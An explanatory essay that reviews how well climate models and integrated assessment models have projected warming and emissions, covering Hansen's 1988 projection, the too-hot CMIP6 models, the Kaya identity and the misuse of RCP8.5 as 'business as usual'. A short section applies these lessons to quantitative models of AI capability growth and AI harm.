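# The track record of climate and integrated assessment models, and its lessons for modelling AI risk

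## Climate models, integrated assessment models and how a projection is scored

A climate model is a physical simulation of how greenhouse gases and other drivers affect temperature and other climate outcomes. An integrated assessment model (IAM) links the economy, energy use, emissions and climate, and sometimes includes the cost of damage from warming. Governments use both when setting emissions targets, and many runs extend to 2100.

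The oldest climate projections are about half a century old, so researchers can compare them with what happened. Researchers have also begun to build quantitative models of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) improves and how much harm it might do, but these have a short record or none. The track record of climate models offers evidence about how long-range models go wrong, provided researchers identify which part of a model failed.

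### The chain from population to response

People and their incomes create demand for energy and land. Burning fuel and clearing forest release greenhouse gases, which build up in the atmosphere and change the planet's energy balance. This change is called radiative forcing and is measured in watts per square metre. Forcing warms the surface, and warming damages crops, property and health. Governments and firms may cut emissions in response to the hazard or warnings of it, which is called policy response. People may also reduce the harm from a given amount of warming, for instance by building sea walls, which is called adaptation. *Annex III* (2022), from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, follows much the same chain, from social and economic development through to the effects of warming on society, which in turn affect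 development.

A climate model covers the middle of this chain. It calculates forcing and temperature from emissions or concentrations that the modeller supplies, and does not simulate the economy or policy decisions. For the IPCC's fifth assessment, climate modellers worked from four ready-made pathways, in which forcing reached 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. The highest is called RCP8.5.

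An IAM starts with the economy, earlier in the causal chain than a climate model, and some IAMs also model how warming affects the economy in turn. The climate physics in an IAM has to require little computing power. For the IPCC's sixth assessment, research teams submitted more than 2,000 emissions pathways, and 1,202 of them included enough information to estimate warming. Nobody could run a full climate model on each, so IAM teams and IPCC assessors use simple climate models, also called emulators, which they tune to match the assessed physical science.

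### Two kinds of integrated assessment model

Cost-benefit IAMs weigh the damage from warming against the cost of cutting emissions. The best known is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the economist William Nordhaus developed in the early 1990s. Its core fits on a page, and Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, writes out the 2016 version. Output Y depends on productivity A, capital K and population L:

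Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Emissions E equal output times its carbon intensity σ (the carbon that each unit of output releases), less the share μ that policy removes, plus emissions from land:

E = σ × (1 − μ) × Y + E_land

Carbon then moves between the atmosphere, the upper ocean and the deep ocean. Forcing from carbon dioxide rises with the logarithm of atmospheric carbon, so every doubling adds the same forcing. Forcing warms the air and the ocean, and a damage function converts air temperature into a percentage loss of output. An imaginary planner chooses consumption and μ for each five-year step to maximise welfare over all future time, giving later welfare less weight. The planner weighs the output lost now by cutting emissions against the output lost later to warming.

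DICE also shows the difference between endogenous and exogenous quantities. Capital, the carbon in each of the three reservoirs and the two temperatures are endogenous, meaning that the model calculates them and they respond to the rest of the model. Population, productivity, carbon intensity and the cost of the technology that would replace fossil fuels are exogenous. The modeller sets their whole path before the run, and nothing during the run can change it. So even DICE includes only part of the feedback between the economy and the climate. Warming lowers output, but it cannot slow productivity growth or change the size of the population. Even a century of heavy spending on clean energy cannot make it cheaper than the modeller's schedule allows.

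A process that the modeller leaves out is in effect exogenous too, with a value of zero. *Integrated Assessment Modeling of Global Climate Change* (Schneider and Lane, 2005) describes a 1980 study, co-authored by Schneider, that estimated the cost of a rise in sea level by adding up the discounted value of property in the flooded areas. The calculation did not allow for people moving or rebuilding inland. Schneider later sorted IAMs into generations, and one feature of the third was that adaptation and technological change had become endogenous.

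Process-based IAMs such as MESSAGE, REMIND, GCAM and IMAGE replace DICE's single carbon-intensity figure with a detailed account of energy and land. They represent competing ways of making electricity, moving people and growing food, and their equations balance energy, money and land together, so a tax on coal has effects throughout the system. A typical study begins with one of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about the century that researchers have turned into figures for population, education, economic growth and urbanisation. The team runs the model once as a baseline, then again with a policy added, often a carbon price or a limit on cumulative emissions. In most studies the model calculates the cheapest way to comply. A simple climate model converts the resulting emissions into warming.

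Riahi, Schaeffer and colleagues write in *Chapter 3* of the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions that the vast majority of IAM pathways leave out climate impacts, and that the models treat social, political and institutional factors only in a rudimentary way. A process-based IAM can therefore be used to find the cheapest route to a target, but generally not to judge whether the target is worth its cost. The modeller also has to specify any tightening of policy, because these models don't simulate governments responding to events such as a drought that frightens voters.

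In lecture slides on how well IAMs capture complex climate risks, the climate economist Franziska Piontek notes that cost-benefit IAMs are fast enough for the many runs that a study of uncertainty needs, but produce unrealistic pathways for cutting emissions. Process-based IAMs inform the IPCC and European Union climate policy, but require too much computing to be run that many times.

| Link | Climate model | Cost-benefit IAM (DICE) | Process-based IAM |
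|---|---|---|---|
| Population and income | Absent | Population and productivity are inputs; output is a result | Population is an input; income is an input or a result |
| Energy and land use | Land use is an input | One input figure for carbon per unit of output | Detailed result |
| Emissions | Input | Result | Result |
| Concentrations | Input or result | Result, from simple equations | Result, from a simple climate model |
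| Forcing and temperature | Detailed result | Result, from simple equations | Result, from a simple climate model |
| Damage | Absent | Result, from one function | Usually absent |
| Response | Absent | Planner's choice of emission cuts | Modeller's choice of policy or target |

### Projections, forecasts, scenarios and baselines

A forecast, which the IPCC calls a "prediction", is a statement of what will happen, while a projection is a statement of what would happen if stated assumptions held. Loterre, an online thesaurus of scientific terms, reproduces the IPCC's definition in its *climate projection* entry. Under that definition, a projection depends on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realized". According to the World Bank's climate glossary, a projection becomes a prediction when someone calls it "most likely".

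Modellers combine the assumptions into a scenario, which Riahi and colleagues define as an integrated description of a possible future of people and their environment. A scenario can be a story, a set of numbers or both, and Riahi and colleagues state that scenarios "are not predictions or forecasts". Projected warming depends heavily on the assumptions. Pathways that extend the policies in force at the end of 2020 lead to median warming of 2.2 to 3.5°C by 2100. The highest scenarios in the literature, which assume fast economic growth and the failure of climate policy nearly everywhere, exceed 5°C. Both projections can be sound because they start from different assumptions.

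A baseline scenario is the one modellers use for comparison. It assumes either no new climate policy or none at all, and the difference between the two has caused a good deal of trouble. In its 2014 glossary, the IPCC defined baselines as assuming no measures beyond those already in force, written into law or planned for adoption, and described them as "counterfactual constructions". Many modellers have instead assumed no climate policy at all, which amounts to a carbon price of zero. Others count pledges that governments have yet to carry out, and some studies use a scenario with emission cuts as their reference. According to *Annex III*, there is no standard definition. Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger (2024) explain in *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling* that in DICE's business-as-usual run, the planner ignores that cutting emissions would reduce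 damage, and so cuts nothing.

Anyone who scores a baseline against real emissions needs to know whether it assumed no climate policy. If it did, and governments have since adopted climate policies, real emissions should fall below the baseline even if the model was perfect.

### Wrong inputs and wrong mechanisms

A projection can miss because its inputs were wrong or because its mechanism was wrong. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) separates these two sources of error for climate models published between 1970 and 2007. Each projection combined physics with an assumption about future emissions, which depend on technology, human behaviour and economic growth that climate modellers cannot be expected to foresee. The paper therefore scores each model twice, comparing projected with observed warming over time and then per unit of forcing.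 Because temperature responds roughly linearly to forcing, dividing warming by forcing removes most of the error caused by a wrong emissions path.

Suppose a model projected that over thirty years forcing would rise by 1.5 watts per square metre and temperature by 0.9°C, but forcing actually rose by 1.0 and temperature by 0.6°C. Although the model projected 50% too much warming, its ratio of warming to forcing, 0.6°C per watt per square metre, was exactly right, so the error came from its forcing inputs. Now suppose a second model projected the same 1.5 watts but only 0.6°C of warming. Its temperature projection matches the observations because two errors cancelled: its forcing was too high and its ratio, 0.4, was a third too low. A reader who checked only the temperature would have picked the second model, even though it is the worse one.

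The climate parts of IAMs provide a real example of mechanism error. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues report that a 2021 comparison by Dietz and colleagues found that most economic models of climate change had much too long a delay between emitting carbon dioxide and warming. These models would have mistimed warming even with correct emissions. The delay made their recommended carbon prices too low, and the 2023 version of DICE has a new climate module in response.

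Some mismatch between a projection and observations is not an error, because the climate varies on its own from year to year and decade to decade. Even a projection with perfect inputs and physics would miss by a little.

For the same reason, we cannot call a conditional projection false when its condition was not met. For example, a projection might be that the world will warm by a further 1.5°C if emissions double by 2050. If emissions instead stay flat and the world warms by 0.8°C, the outcome neither refutes nor confirms the projection, which applied only if emissions doubled. Testing it requires correcting for the difference in emissions, as Hausfather and colleagues did, or rerunning the old model with the emissions that occurred.

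That protection covers less than modellers sometimes suggest. Critics may fairly object to a condition that was already implausible when the projection was published, without disputing the conditional statement itself. And an author who presents a baseline as the expected future has made a forecast, which others may score as one.

Which quantities are inputs and which are calculated by the mechanism also depends on the model. Emissions are an input to a climate model, so its builders can disclaim responsibility for a bad emissions path. An IAM's builders can't, because projecting emissions is a large part of the model's purpose. Carbon intensity is an input in DICE and a result in REMIND. Making a quantity exogenous moves any error in it from the mechanism to the inputs, which helps in assigning blame but doesn't make the projection more accurate for the people who rely on it.

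Another reason IAMs are harder to score than climate models is that no simple ratio can remove the effect of a wrong guess about income or oil prices from an emissions path. Most of the methods the IPCC lists for evaluating IAMs vary a model's assumptions or compare models with one another, and only comparison with historical patterns tests a model against real-world data.

*ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) points out that researchers must wait decades to test climate projections on data the modellers had not seen, and by then newer models will have long since replaced the ones under test. Researchers can instead use a hindcast, in which they start a model in the past and compare its output with what then happened. *ClimateBench v2.0* scores models on recent observed changes and on three much older climates, the earliest from 127,000 years ago.

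### The same questions for models of AI

An AI capability model is a quantitative model of how fast AI systems improve and when they reach named milestones, such as the ability to do a software engineer's job. Its inputs are typically the growth of computing power, money and research effort, and its mechanism is a rule for how these improve AI systems. It resembles the economic half of an IAM more than a climate model, because no law of physics determines how much capability a given amount of computing produces, and the modeller has to infer the rule from past trends. AI systems also help with AI research, so the modeller has to decide whether the speed of research should be exogenous, like productivity in DICE, or should respond to the progress that the model projects.

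An AI harm model takes the AI capability projected by a capability model and estimates the probability and size of the resulting damage. For a harm such as cyberattack, the modeller needs to know how many people would attempt it, how much AI raises their chance of success, how much damage a successful attack does and what defenders do in the meantime. These correspond to damage and response in climate modelling, which most process-based IAMs leave out or leave to the modeller. The worst AI harms have never happened, so there is little data for a hindcast, and there is no equivalent of the ancient climates used to test climate models. Leaving defenders out of the model amounts to setting their effect to zero, as the 1980 study did for the owners of flooded property.

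Several errors in the climate chain could recur in these two kinds of model, including a mistaken growth rate, a technology cost on a fixed schedule, a baseline that readers took for a forecast, and a missing response. Each belongs to a different link in the chain. The link from greenhouse gases to temperature has the longest and cleanest record.

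## From greenhouse gases to temperature: the record of the physical models

Hausfather and colleagues carried out the broadest test of climate models against later temperatures. They looked for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both a projected path for global temperature and the carbon dioxide concentrations behind it. They found eleven, some with several scenarios, which gave them 14 projections, the earliest from 1970. They then added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports, of 1990, 1996 and 2001, for a total of 17. They also analysed the 2007 report but left it out of the count because they could learn little from only ten years of observations.

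Most of the models from before 1988 were energy balance models, which track the heat entering and leaving the Earth without simulating winds or currents. Later projections came from general circulation models or from simple models tuned to match them. General circulation models divide the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and calculate how air, heat and moisture move through it. One of the 17 was a 1977 projection by William Nordhaus, who later built DICE.

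The researchers compared each projection only with temperatures from after its publication, up to 2017 or the projection's last year. Modellers could not have tuned their models to these later temperatures. A good hindcast, however, may owe something to tuning, because modellers often adjust uncertain parameters by checking a model against the past.

### Scoring by time and by forcing

The first comparison was of warming over time. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between its trend and the observed trend included zero. Ten of the 17 projections passed, four overestimated warming and three underestimated it.

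However, eight of the 17 had assumed forcing that rose significantly faster or slower than it really did. For the second comparison, the researchers expressed each model's warming per unit of forcing as a transient climate response (TCR). A model's TCR is how much it has warmed by the time carbon dioxide doubles, in a run where the concentration rises by 1% a year. Doubling takes about 70 years at that rate. Nobody can run this experiment on the real Earth, but past warming and forcing give an implied value:

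implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT / ΔF

ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing over the same period, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which the researchers set at 3.7 watts per square metre. If forcing rose by 1.0 watt per square metre while the surface warmed by 0.5°C, the implied TCR would be 1.85°C. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

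The three failures had different causes. The first, a 1971 model by Rasool and Schneider, warmed too little. In *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the test, attributes this mainly to the model not letting the stratosphere adjust and leaving out the sunlight that water vapour absorbs. Schneider identified the problem in 1975 and published a far more accurate calculation with Thompson in 1981. The second, a 1970 projection by Mitchell, was almost exactly right about temperature, but only because the model's excessive sensitivity offset forcing that was too low. Several other models from the 1970s had milder versions of these two errors. They responded too strongly because they ignored the time the ocean takes to absorb heat, and their forcing was too low because they counted only carbon dioxide. The third failure, a low-emissions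 scenario that James Hansen's team published in 1988, exposed a limit of the scoring method.

The count of 14 slightly overstates the models' success. Estimates of the real forcing are uncertain, mostly because of aerosols, the fine particles that reflect sunlight and affect clouds. The observed implied TCR therefore has a wide margin of error, which makes the test easier to pass. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 means perfect agreement and below 0 means it did worse than assuming no change. The average was 0.69 on both comparisons. Correcting for forcing raised the IPCC's 1990 projection from 0.63 to 0.86 but lowered Mitchell's from 0.91 to 0.41. The 17 projections are also not all independent, since three came from Hansen's 1988 model. Schmidt works at the NASA institute that built that model, though he and his coauthors published their data and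 code for others to check.

### Hansen's 1988 projection

In *Global climate changes as forecast by Goddard Institute for Space Studies three-dimensional model* (1988), Hansen, Fung and colleagues used grid cells of 8 by 10 degrees, roughly 900 by 1,100 kilometres at the equator. They held the heat carried by ocean currents at its present-day values. Scenario A had high emissions, scenario C had drastic cuts, and they called scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three". Hansen presented the results to the US Senate in June 1988.

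From 1988 to 2017, scenario B warmed about 54% more than the world did. Its forcing also grew 27% faster than the central estimate of what happened, largely because the team had assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigeration and aerosol cans. The formula separates the two errors. F₂ₓ is the same for the model and the world, so it cancels:

model's implied TCR / observed implied TCR = 1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21

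The model therefore warmed about 21% too much per unit of forcing. Combined with forcing that was about 27% too high, this made its total warming about 54% too high (1.27 × 1.21 ≈ 1.54). If the real TCR is 1.8°C, the model's was about 2.2°C.

Other evidence points to an oversensitive model. RealClimate (2011), a blog by climate scientists, puts the model's equilibrium sensitivity, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide once the ocean has fully caught up, at 4.2°C, against a best estimate of about 3°C. Because the ocean warms slowly, only part of this 40% excess would show within thirty years. Some of the 21% excess may also come from comparing different measurements. The models report air temperature everywhere, while the observations use water temperature over the ocean, which has warmed more slowly. Hausfather and colleagues estimate that this makes model trends look about 7% too high.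 Correcting for it would cut the excess to about 13%. Scenario B passed the second comparison even without the correction.

Roger Pielke Jr., a longstanding critic of how climate scientists check their forecasts, objected in a comment under Schmidt's post that the test confirmed what had "been long obvious, the Hansen forecasts ran hot". He did not blame Hansen for failing to foresee energy use or policy, and he proposed picking the scenario that proved closest to reality and scoring its temperatures. But the scenarios were too far apart for this to remove the forcing error, which was 27% in B and 97% in A. Pielke's stronger argument is that the successive IPCC projections differed, so they could not all be right. All three can pass a test with wide margins without the test showing which was best. Someone who planned around scenario B in 1988 would also have expected half as much warming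 again as occurred, whatever the cause.

The size of the overshoot depends on the end date. From 1984 to 2010, scenario B projected warming of 0.27°C per decade, while NASA's record shows about 0.19°C. By January 2026, RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* put the trends since 1984 at 0.29°C and 0.23°C, so the excess had fallen from about 40% to about 26%. It fell because observed warming had sped up, not because the model had improved.

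### Why this link did well

Energy is conserved, so any heat that enters the climate system and does not leave must warm something. Forcing F adds heat. As the surface warms by T, it radiates more heat to space, by an amount λT, and it also loses heat to the deep ocean. While the deep ocean has barely warmed, that loss is roughly proportional to surface warming too, and can be written κT. Setting the heat gained equal to the heat lost gives:

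F = λT + κT, so T = F / (λ + κ)

In this approximation, warming is proportional to forcing, and two numbers determine the ratio. A model can put storms and currents in the wrong places and still project global temperature well if their combined effect on those two numbers is about right. Errors in the inputs also don't grow, since 10% too much forcing gives about 10% too much warming.

The approximation requires forcing to change slowly and steadily, which it did not do in Hansen's scenario C. Forcing in that scenario levelled off after 2000, but the surface kept warming because the deep ocean drew less heat from it as the deep ocean itself warmed. Dividing that warming by the small change in forcing gave an implied TCR that was too high. Scenarios A and B, which came from the same model, passed the implied TCR test.

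Greenhouse forcing has also been large compared with natural swings in temperature. George Tselioudis, another commenter on Schmidt's post, argued that it had so dominated natural variability over fifty years that even models with no real ocean circulation captured the warming trend.

The models could be scored because thermometers measure temperature independently of them, and several groups compile the readings separately. Eight datasets put the 2025 global temperature between 1.33 and 1.53°C above its pre-industrial level. Most of that spread comes from sparse nineteenth-century readings, and the datasets agree closely on the warming since 1970. Forcing has no equally direct record, so the second comparison has wider margins. Errors in AI capability models could be divided in the same way if someone measured both the models' inputs and their outputs.

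### Rainfall and regional patterns

Conservation of energy limits how much heat the planet gains but does little to determine where rain falls. Rainfall depends on clouds, radiation, the land surface and air movements at many scales, some too small for the models' grids to resolve. *Systematic Benchmarking of Climate Models* (Hassler, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models still misjudge the strength and timing of regional rainfall, including in the monsoon regions. Many also produce a second band of heavy tropical rain that does not exist. This error has shrunk over successive generations of models, but removing it completely may take decades.

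Some temperature-related errors have also persisted. In the models, the lower and middle atmosphere warms too fast, especially in the tropics, and the Arctic loses too little sea ice for each degree of global warming. The models also tend to show the eastern equatorial Pacific warming as it does during El Niño, the warm phase of a natural cycle in the tropical Pacific, but that region has cooled in recent decades. Because the errors differ in direction, the models' record on global temperature is not grounds for trusting their projections of local rainfall or sea ice.

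### The CMIP6 models that ran too hot

Since 1995, modelling centres have run common experiments through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and the IPCC draws on the results. Newer models have not always matched observed global temperatures better than older ones. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, a December 2025 article by Hausfather, compares three generations of models with temperatures up to 2025.

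| Models | Run around | Average warming since 1970, against observations | Trends since the early 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 | 2004 | About right | Too slow |
| CMIP5 | 2011 | About 10% too fast | Too slow |
| CMIP6, all models | 2020 | 23–25% too fast | Close, or slightly too slow |
| CMIP6, without the most and least sensitive | 2020 | Similar to CMIP5 | Somewhat slow, but observations within the models' range |

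Some unusually sensitive models, with equilibrium sensitivities above 5°C, raised the CMIP6 average. Hausfather and others call these "hot models", and they reproduced past temperatures poorly. In its 2021 report, the IPCC stopped treating all models equally and in effect weighted them by performance. Hausfather and other researchers later proposed the simpler method of keeping only models with a TCR between 1.4 and 2.2°C, the range the IPCC judged likely. The average of all CMIP6 models passes 1.5°C of warming around 2025, while the average of the screened models passes it around 2030.

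The IPCC based its range partly on past warming, so the screened models' good fit to the trend since 1970 is partly built in. This is not true of the early projections. The screening also assumes that the past record is a fair guide to the climate's sensitivity, and the last few years have put that in dispute.

### Whether the warmth since 2023 fits the models

The years 2023 to 2025 averaged 1.47°C above the 1850–1900 average, according to the Met Office's *2025 continues series of world's three warmest years*. The research group Berkeley Earth estimates that greenhouse gases and natural variation alone had less than a one-in-100 chance of producing such warmth. In the January edition of Carbon Brief's *State of the climate* series, Hausfather (2026) lists other likely contributors: falling emissions of sulphur dioxide, which forms cooling aerosols, and a strong peak in the solar cycle.

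Whether the models predicted recent temperatures depends on which models one uses. In a middle-of-the-road emissions scenario, the average of 37 CMIP6 models almost exactly matches the temperature of 2025, but that average includes the hot models. Temperatures in 2023–25 were above the central line of the IPCC's weighted projection, though generally within its range. So Tim Osborn, director of the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, could fairly tell the Met Office that warming continues "in line with predictions", while other scientists see signs that the IPCC's central estimate is too low.

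Models project faster warming when greenhouse gases rise while cooling aerosols decline, so some acceleration was expected. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) estimates human-caused warming at 0.27°C per decade over 2016–2025, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4°C, compared with a long-term trend of about 0.2°C per decade. The raw trend over the past 15 years is about 0.4°C per decade, but that period began with a strong La Niña and ended soon after an El Niño. Hausfather thinks natural variability quite likely accounts for part of that trend.

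An earlier gap between models and observations is a reason for caution in interpreting the present one. Between 1998 and 2012, the world appeared to warm more slowly than the models projected, and critics emphasized the difference. Natural variability that later reversed caused part of it, and a switch from ships to buoys for measuring sea temperature caused another part. The present gap between observations and the CMIP5 models is larger and in the opposite direction.

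The models match the observed surface temperature better than the observed build-up of heat. Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy it absorbs and the energy it radiates, rose from an average of 0.79 watts per square metre over 2006–18 to 1.12 over 2013–25, according to Carbon Brief's *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming*. A 2025 paper by Mauritsen and colleagues, summarised by Eos, found the imbalance to be almost double what models had predicted. The models may misrepresent the pattern of sea surface temperatures or the effect of aerosols. Merchant and colleagues (2025), who link the extra heat to the surface record, estimate that underlying sea surface warming rose from 0.06°C per decade in the late 1980s to 0.27°C per decade in 2019–23. Without that acceleration, they cannot explain 44% of the difference between the 2023–24 temperature peak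 and the one in 2015–16.

Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates of Future Warming*, used both kinds of evidence to estimate the real TCR. Across models, faster warming in recent decades goes with a higher TCR, and the warming observed over 1981–2024 corresponds to a TCR of 1.7°C. Applying the same method to satellite measurements of the split between sunlight absorbed and heat radiated over 2001–2024 gave 2.4°C. No model matched both observed trends.

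The team next trained a statistical model to recognise natural variation in maps of surface temperature and subtracted its effect, but this did little to close the gap. The gap narrowed more when the team used the same years for both methods. This raised the temperature-based estimate to 2.0°C, and the ranges from the two methods then overlapped between 1.9 and 2.6°C. Earlier studies had stopped at 2014, after a run of naturally cool years, and the team calculates that those studies' estimates were about 0.3°C too low.

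If the new range is right, the screening of CMIP6 models kept some that are not sensitive enough and removed some that are realistic. The hottest models, with a TCR near 3°C, would still fall outside the range. The evidence is not yet strong enough to settle this. The satellite series covers only 24 years and there is no other satellite product to compare it with, though ocean floats show a similar trend. Natural variability could also explain why the temperature-based estimate rises when the earlier years are dropped. *The world is on track to warm 25% more than the official projections say* (Aris, 2026) reports that the climate scientist Drew Shindell welcomed the filtering but was not convinced that radiation trends are a good way to judge models. Gyuleva told Aris that the results needed confirmation from other sources. Aris's opening line, that the discarded models "were right", goes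 further than the paper, which concludes only that high-sensitivity models are becoming harder to exclude.

More record years are coming, but they will not resolve the argument quickly. Hausfather's November 2026 edition of *State of the climate* projects about 1.52°C for 2026, with a 67% chance of a record, and about 1.7°C for 2027 as the strongest El Niño yet measured releases heat from the Pacific. How far temperatures fall afterwards will be a better test. Gyuleva's best estimate of the TCR is 2.25°C and the IPCC's is 1.8°C, so if hers is correct, the IPCC's is 20% too low. By comparison, the IPCC's 1990 projection assumed that forcing would grow 55% faster than it did.

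## From economic growth to emissions: the record of the baseline scenarios

The emissions that climate modellers take as given come from IAM teams, who have to project population, wealth and energy use as far as 2100. To find out where such a projection went wrong, researchers split emissions into four factors with the Kaya identity, named after the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × carbon per unit of energy

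Income means gross domestic product (GDP). Modellers call the third factor energy intensity and the fourth carbon intensity. The single carbon-intensity figure in DICE is the product of these two. The identity is true by definition, because population, income and energy cancel out and leave emissions. It cannot explain why emissions rise, but researchers can use it to trace an error to a particular factor.

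### How errors multiply

Suppose a modeller projects that over fifty years population will grow by 30%, income per person will double, energy intensity will fall by 40% and carbon intensity will stay the same. Projected emissions rise by 56% (1.3 × 2 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.56). Now suppose that income per person grows by only 70% and carbon intensity falls by 15%, while the other two factors turn out as projected. Actual emissions rise by 13% (1.3 × 1.7 × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 1.13). The projected levels of income per person and carbon intensity were each about 18% too high, which made projected emissions 38% too high and their projected growth more than four times the actual growth.

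Errors also compound over time. If projected income growth is one percentage point a year too fast, and the other factors are right, projected emissions are about 13% too high after 12 years and more than double the correct level after 80.

However, income appears in two of the factors, so they are not independent. A modeller who gets energy use right but income 18% too high will have energy intensity 15% too low, and the errors cancel. This helps to explain the outcome of an early dispute about the IPCC's scenarios. In 2003 Ian Castles and David Henderson argued that the modellers had exaggerated growth in poor countries, and therefore emissions, by comparing incomes at market exchange rates instead of by what money buys locally. Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2020) report in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* that later studies found the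 choice made little difference to projected emissions.

### The scenario families

The IPCC published its first scenarios in 1990 and a second set in 1992. In 2000 it replaced them with a family called SRES, after the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The SRES storylines differed in whether the world's regions converged or diverged and in whether people put economic growth or the environment first. Governments had told the IPCC to leave climate policy out of the 1992 and 2000 sets, so their low-emissions scenarios relied on other causes, such as rapid technical progress.

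The IPCC then left scenario development to the research community. Climate modellers needed new inputs before anyone could write new storylines, so researchers chose four pathways, the RCPs, from the existing literature. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds et al., 2011) describes a review of 324 published scenarios, of which 37, from seven modelling teams, met the selection criteria. The researchers wanted an even number of pathways so that none would look like the obvious middle one. Each of the four came from a different IAM, so RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 differ in more than their climate policy.

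The SSPs later supplied the missing storylines. A name such as SSP5-8.5 combines the number of a storyline with a level of forcing in 2100. The fifth storyline describes growth fuelled by coal, oil and gas. The CMIP7 scenarios of 2026 have plain names instead, from High to Very Low.

The highest scenarios in the SRES, RCP and SSP families lead to similar warming, although they assume quite different societies. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran them through one simple climate model and got between 4.6 and 4.9°C in 2100. RCP8.5 assumes a large population whose incomes grow slowly, while SSP5-8.5 assumes fast economic growth. The similar results are not independent estimates, because RCP8.5 was based on a revised SRES storyline and modellers designed SSP5-8.5 to reach the same forcing as RCP8.5.

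### Three decades of emissions against the scenarios

Van Vuuren checked the SRES scenarios early on against data for 1990–2000 and saw no immediate need for a large update. Pedersen and colleagues later compared the scenarios of 1990, 1992 and 2000 and the SSP baselines with nearly three decades of data on carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry, up to 2018. Emissions had grown by 1.7% a year since 1990. After 2000 they exceeded all the 1990 scenarios, but they stayed well within the ranges of the later sets and generally close to the medium scenarios. The team found no systematic bias at the global level.

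That result is partly due to errors that offset one another. Emissions grew quickly from 1999 to 2012 and more slowly before and after. During the fast years some researchers complained that the scenarios were too low, and a few asked whether even the top of the RCP range was high enough. In slow periods the complaint was that the scenarios were too high. Regional errors also offset one another. Most scenarios had emissions growing too fast in the rich countries of the OECD and too slowly elsewhere, above all in China and India. This may be partly because factories moved out of the OECD, but the study could not establish how much of the error this explains.

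The 1992 scenarios overestimated the growth of non-fossil energy. They projected 2.8 to 4.9% a year, but it grew by 1.7%, no faster than fossil energy. Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario can be right for the wrong reasons. Detlef van Vuuren, one of the co-authors, also helped to build several of the scenarios they tested.

A less favourable result came from Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020), in *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*. One of the four authors was Roger Pielke Jr., the critic of Hansen's 1988 forecasts. They looked only at baselines, both the SSP ones and those in the database for the IPCC's fifth assessment, and only at the years after 2005, when most of these scenarios begin. For each Kaya factor X they calculated a continuous growth rate up to year t:

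g = 100 × [ln(X_t) − ln(X_2005)] / (t − 2005)

Growth rates in this form add up, so the error in emissions growth is the sum of the errors in the four factors. The team subtracted observed growth in 2005–2017 from projected growth in 2005–2020. (The end dates differ because the scenarios report only every five or ten years.)

Energy emissions grew more slowly than in 83% of the fifth-assessment baselines and 73% of the SSP baselines, mostly because income per person grew less than projected. The SSP baselines overestimated income growth in every region, and most of the fifth-assessment baselines did so in every region except Asia. Projections of population and global energy intensity were close to correct, and those of carbon intensity were slightly too high.

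The financial crisis accounts for only part of the error. When the team left out 2008 and 2009, the income error nearly vanished in the OECD but hardly changed in Africa, the Middle East and Latin America. The Syrian civil war and Venezuela's inflation crisis better match the timing of the error in those regions. A more general cause is the way economists forecast growth. The SSP teams based their income figures up to 2018 on International Monetary Fund forecasts, which have tended to be too high. Recessions are usually larger than booms, so a forecaster who projects a smooth path will on average project too much growth.

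The two studies can largely be reconciled because they tested different scenarios over different periods. Pedersen and colleagues started in 1990 and included a decade of rapid growth that earlier modellers had not expected. Burgess and colleagues tested newer scenarios, which start in the middle of that boom, against a period in which it ended. Pedersen and colleagues also found that emissions since 2010 were at the low end of the SSP baselines and that world GDP growth since 2005 was below their range. So the baselines have not always been too high, but the latest ones were for most of their first dozen years, which is a short test for scenarios that run to 2100.

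Climate policy, which these baselines leave out, may explain some of the shortfall in emissions. But it had little to do with wars or the financial crisis, so it does not explain the error in income.

For the years to 2040, Burgess and colleagues compared the baselines with projections by the International Energy Agency (IEA) and found that carbon intensity was a main source of the difference. The highest baselines made the most extreme assumptions about coal, with use per person rising to a multiple of its starting level by 2100, while the IEA expected it to fall even if governments took no further action. The baselines also greatly overestimated the cost of solar power. Burgess and colleagues thought income might still catch up with the baselines by 2100 if growth was strong, but that emissions would not, because the coal assumptions had become implausible.

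### How a high-end case became "business as usual"

*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a scenario built with the MESSAGE model. It assumes a high population, relatively slow income growth, modest technical progress and no climate policy. In the scenario, coal use rises about fivefold by 2100 and carbon dioxide emissions triple. When oil runs short later in the century, industry makes vehicle fuel from coal. The resulting forcing is near the 90th percentile of the baselines then in the literature.

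Many papers nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments did nothing about the climate. In *On the death of RCP8.5* (May 2026), Hausfather, Peters and Forster attribute this partly to a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who make scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

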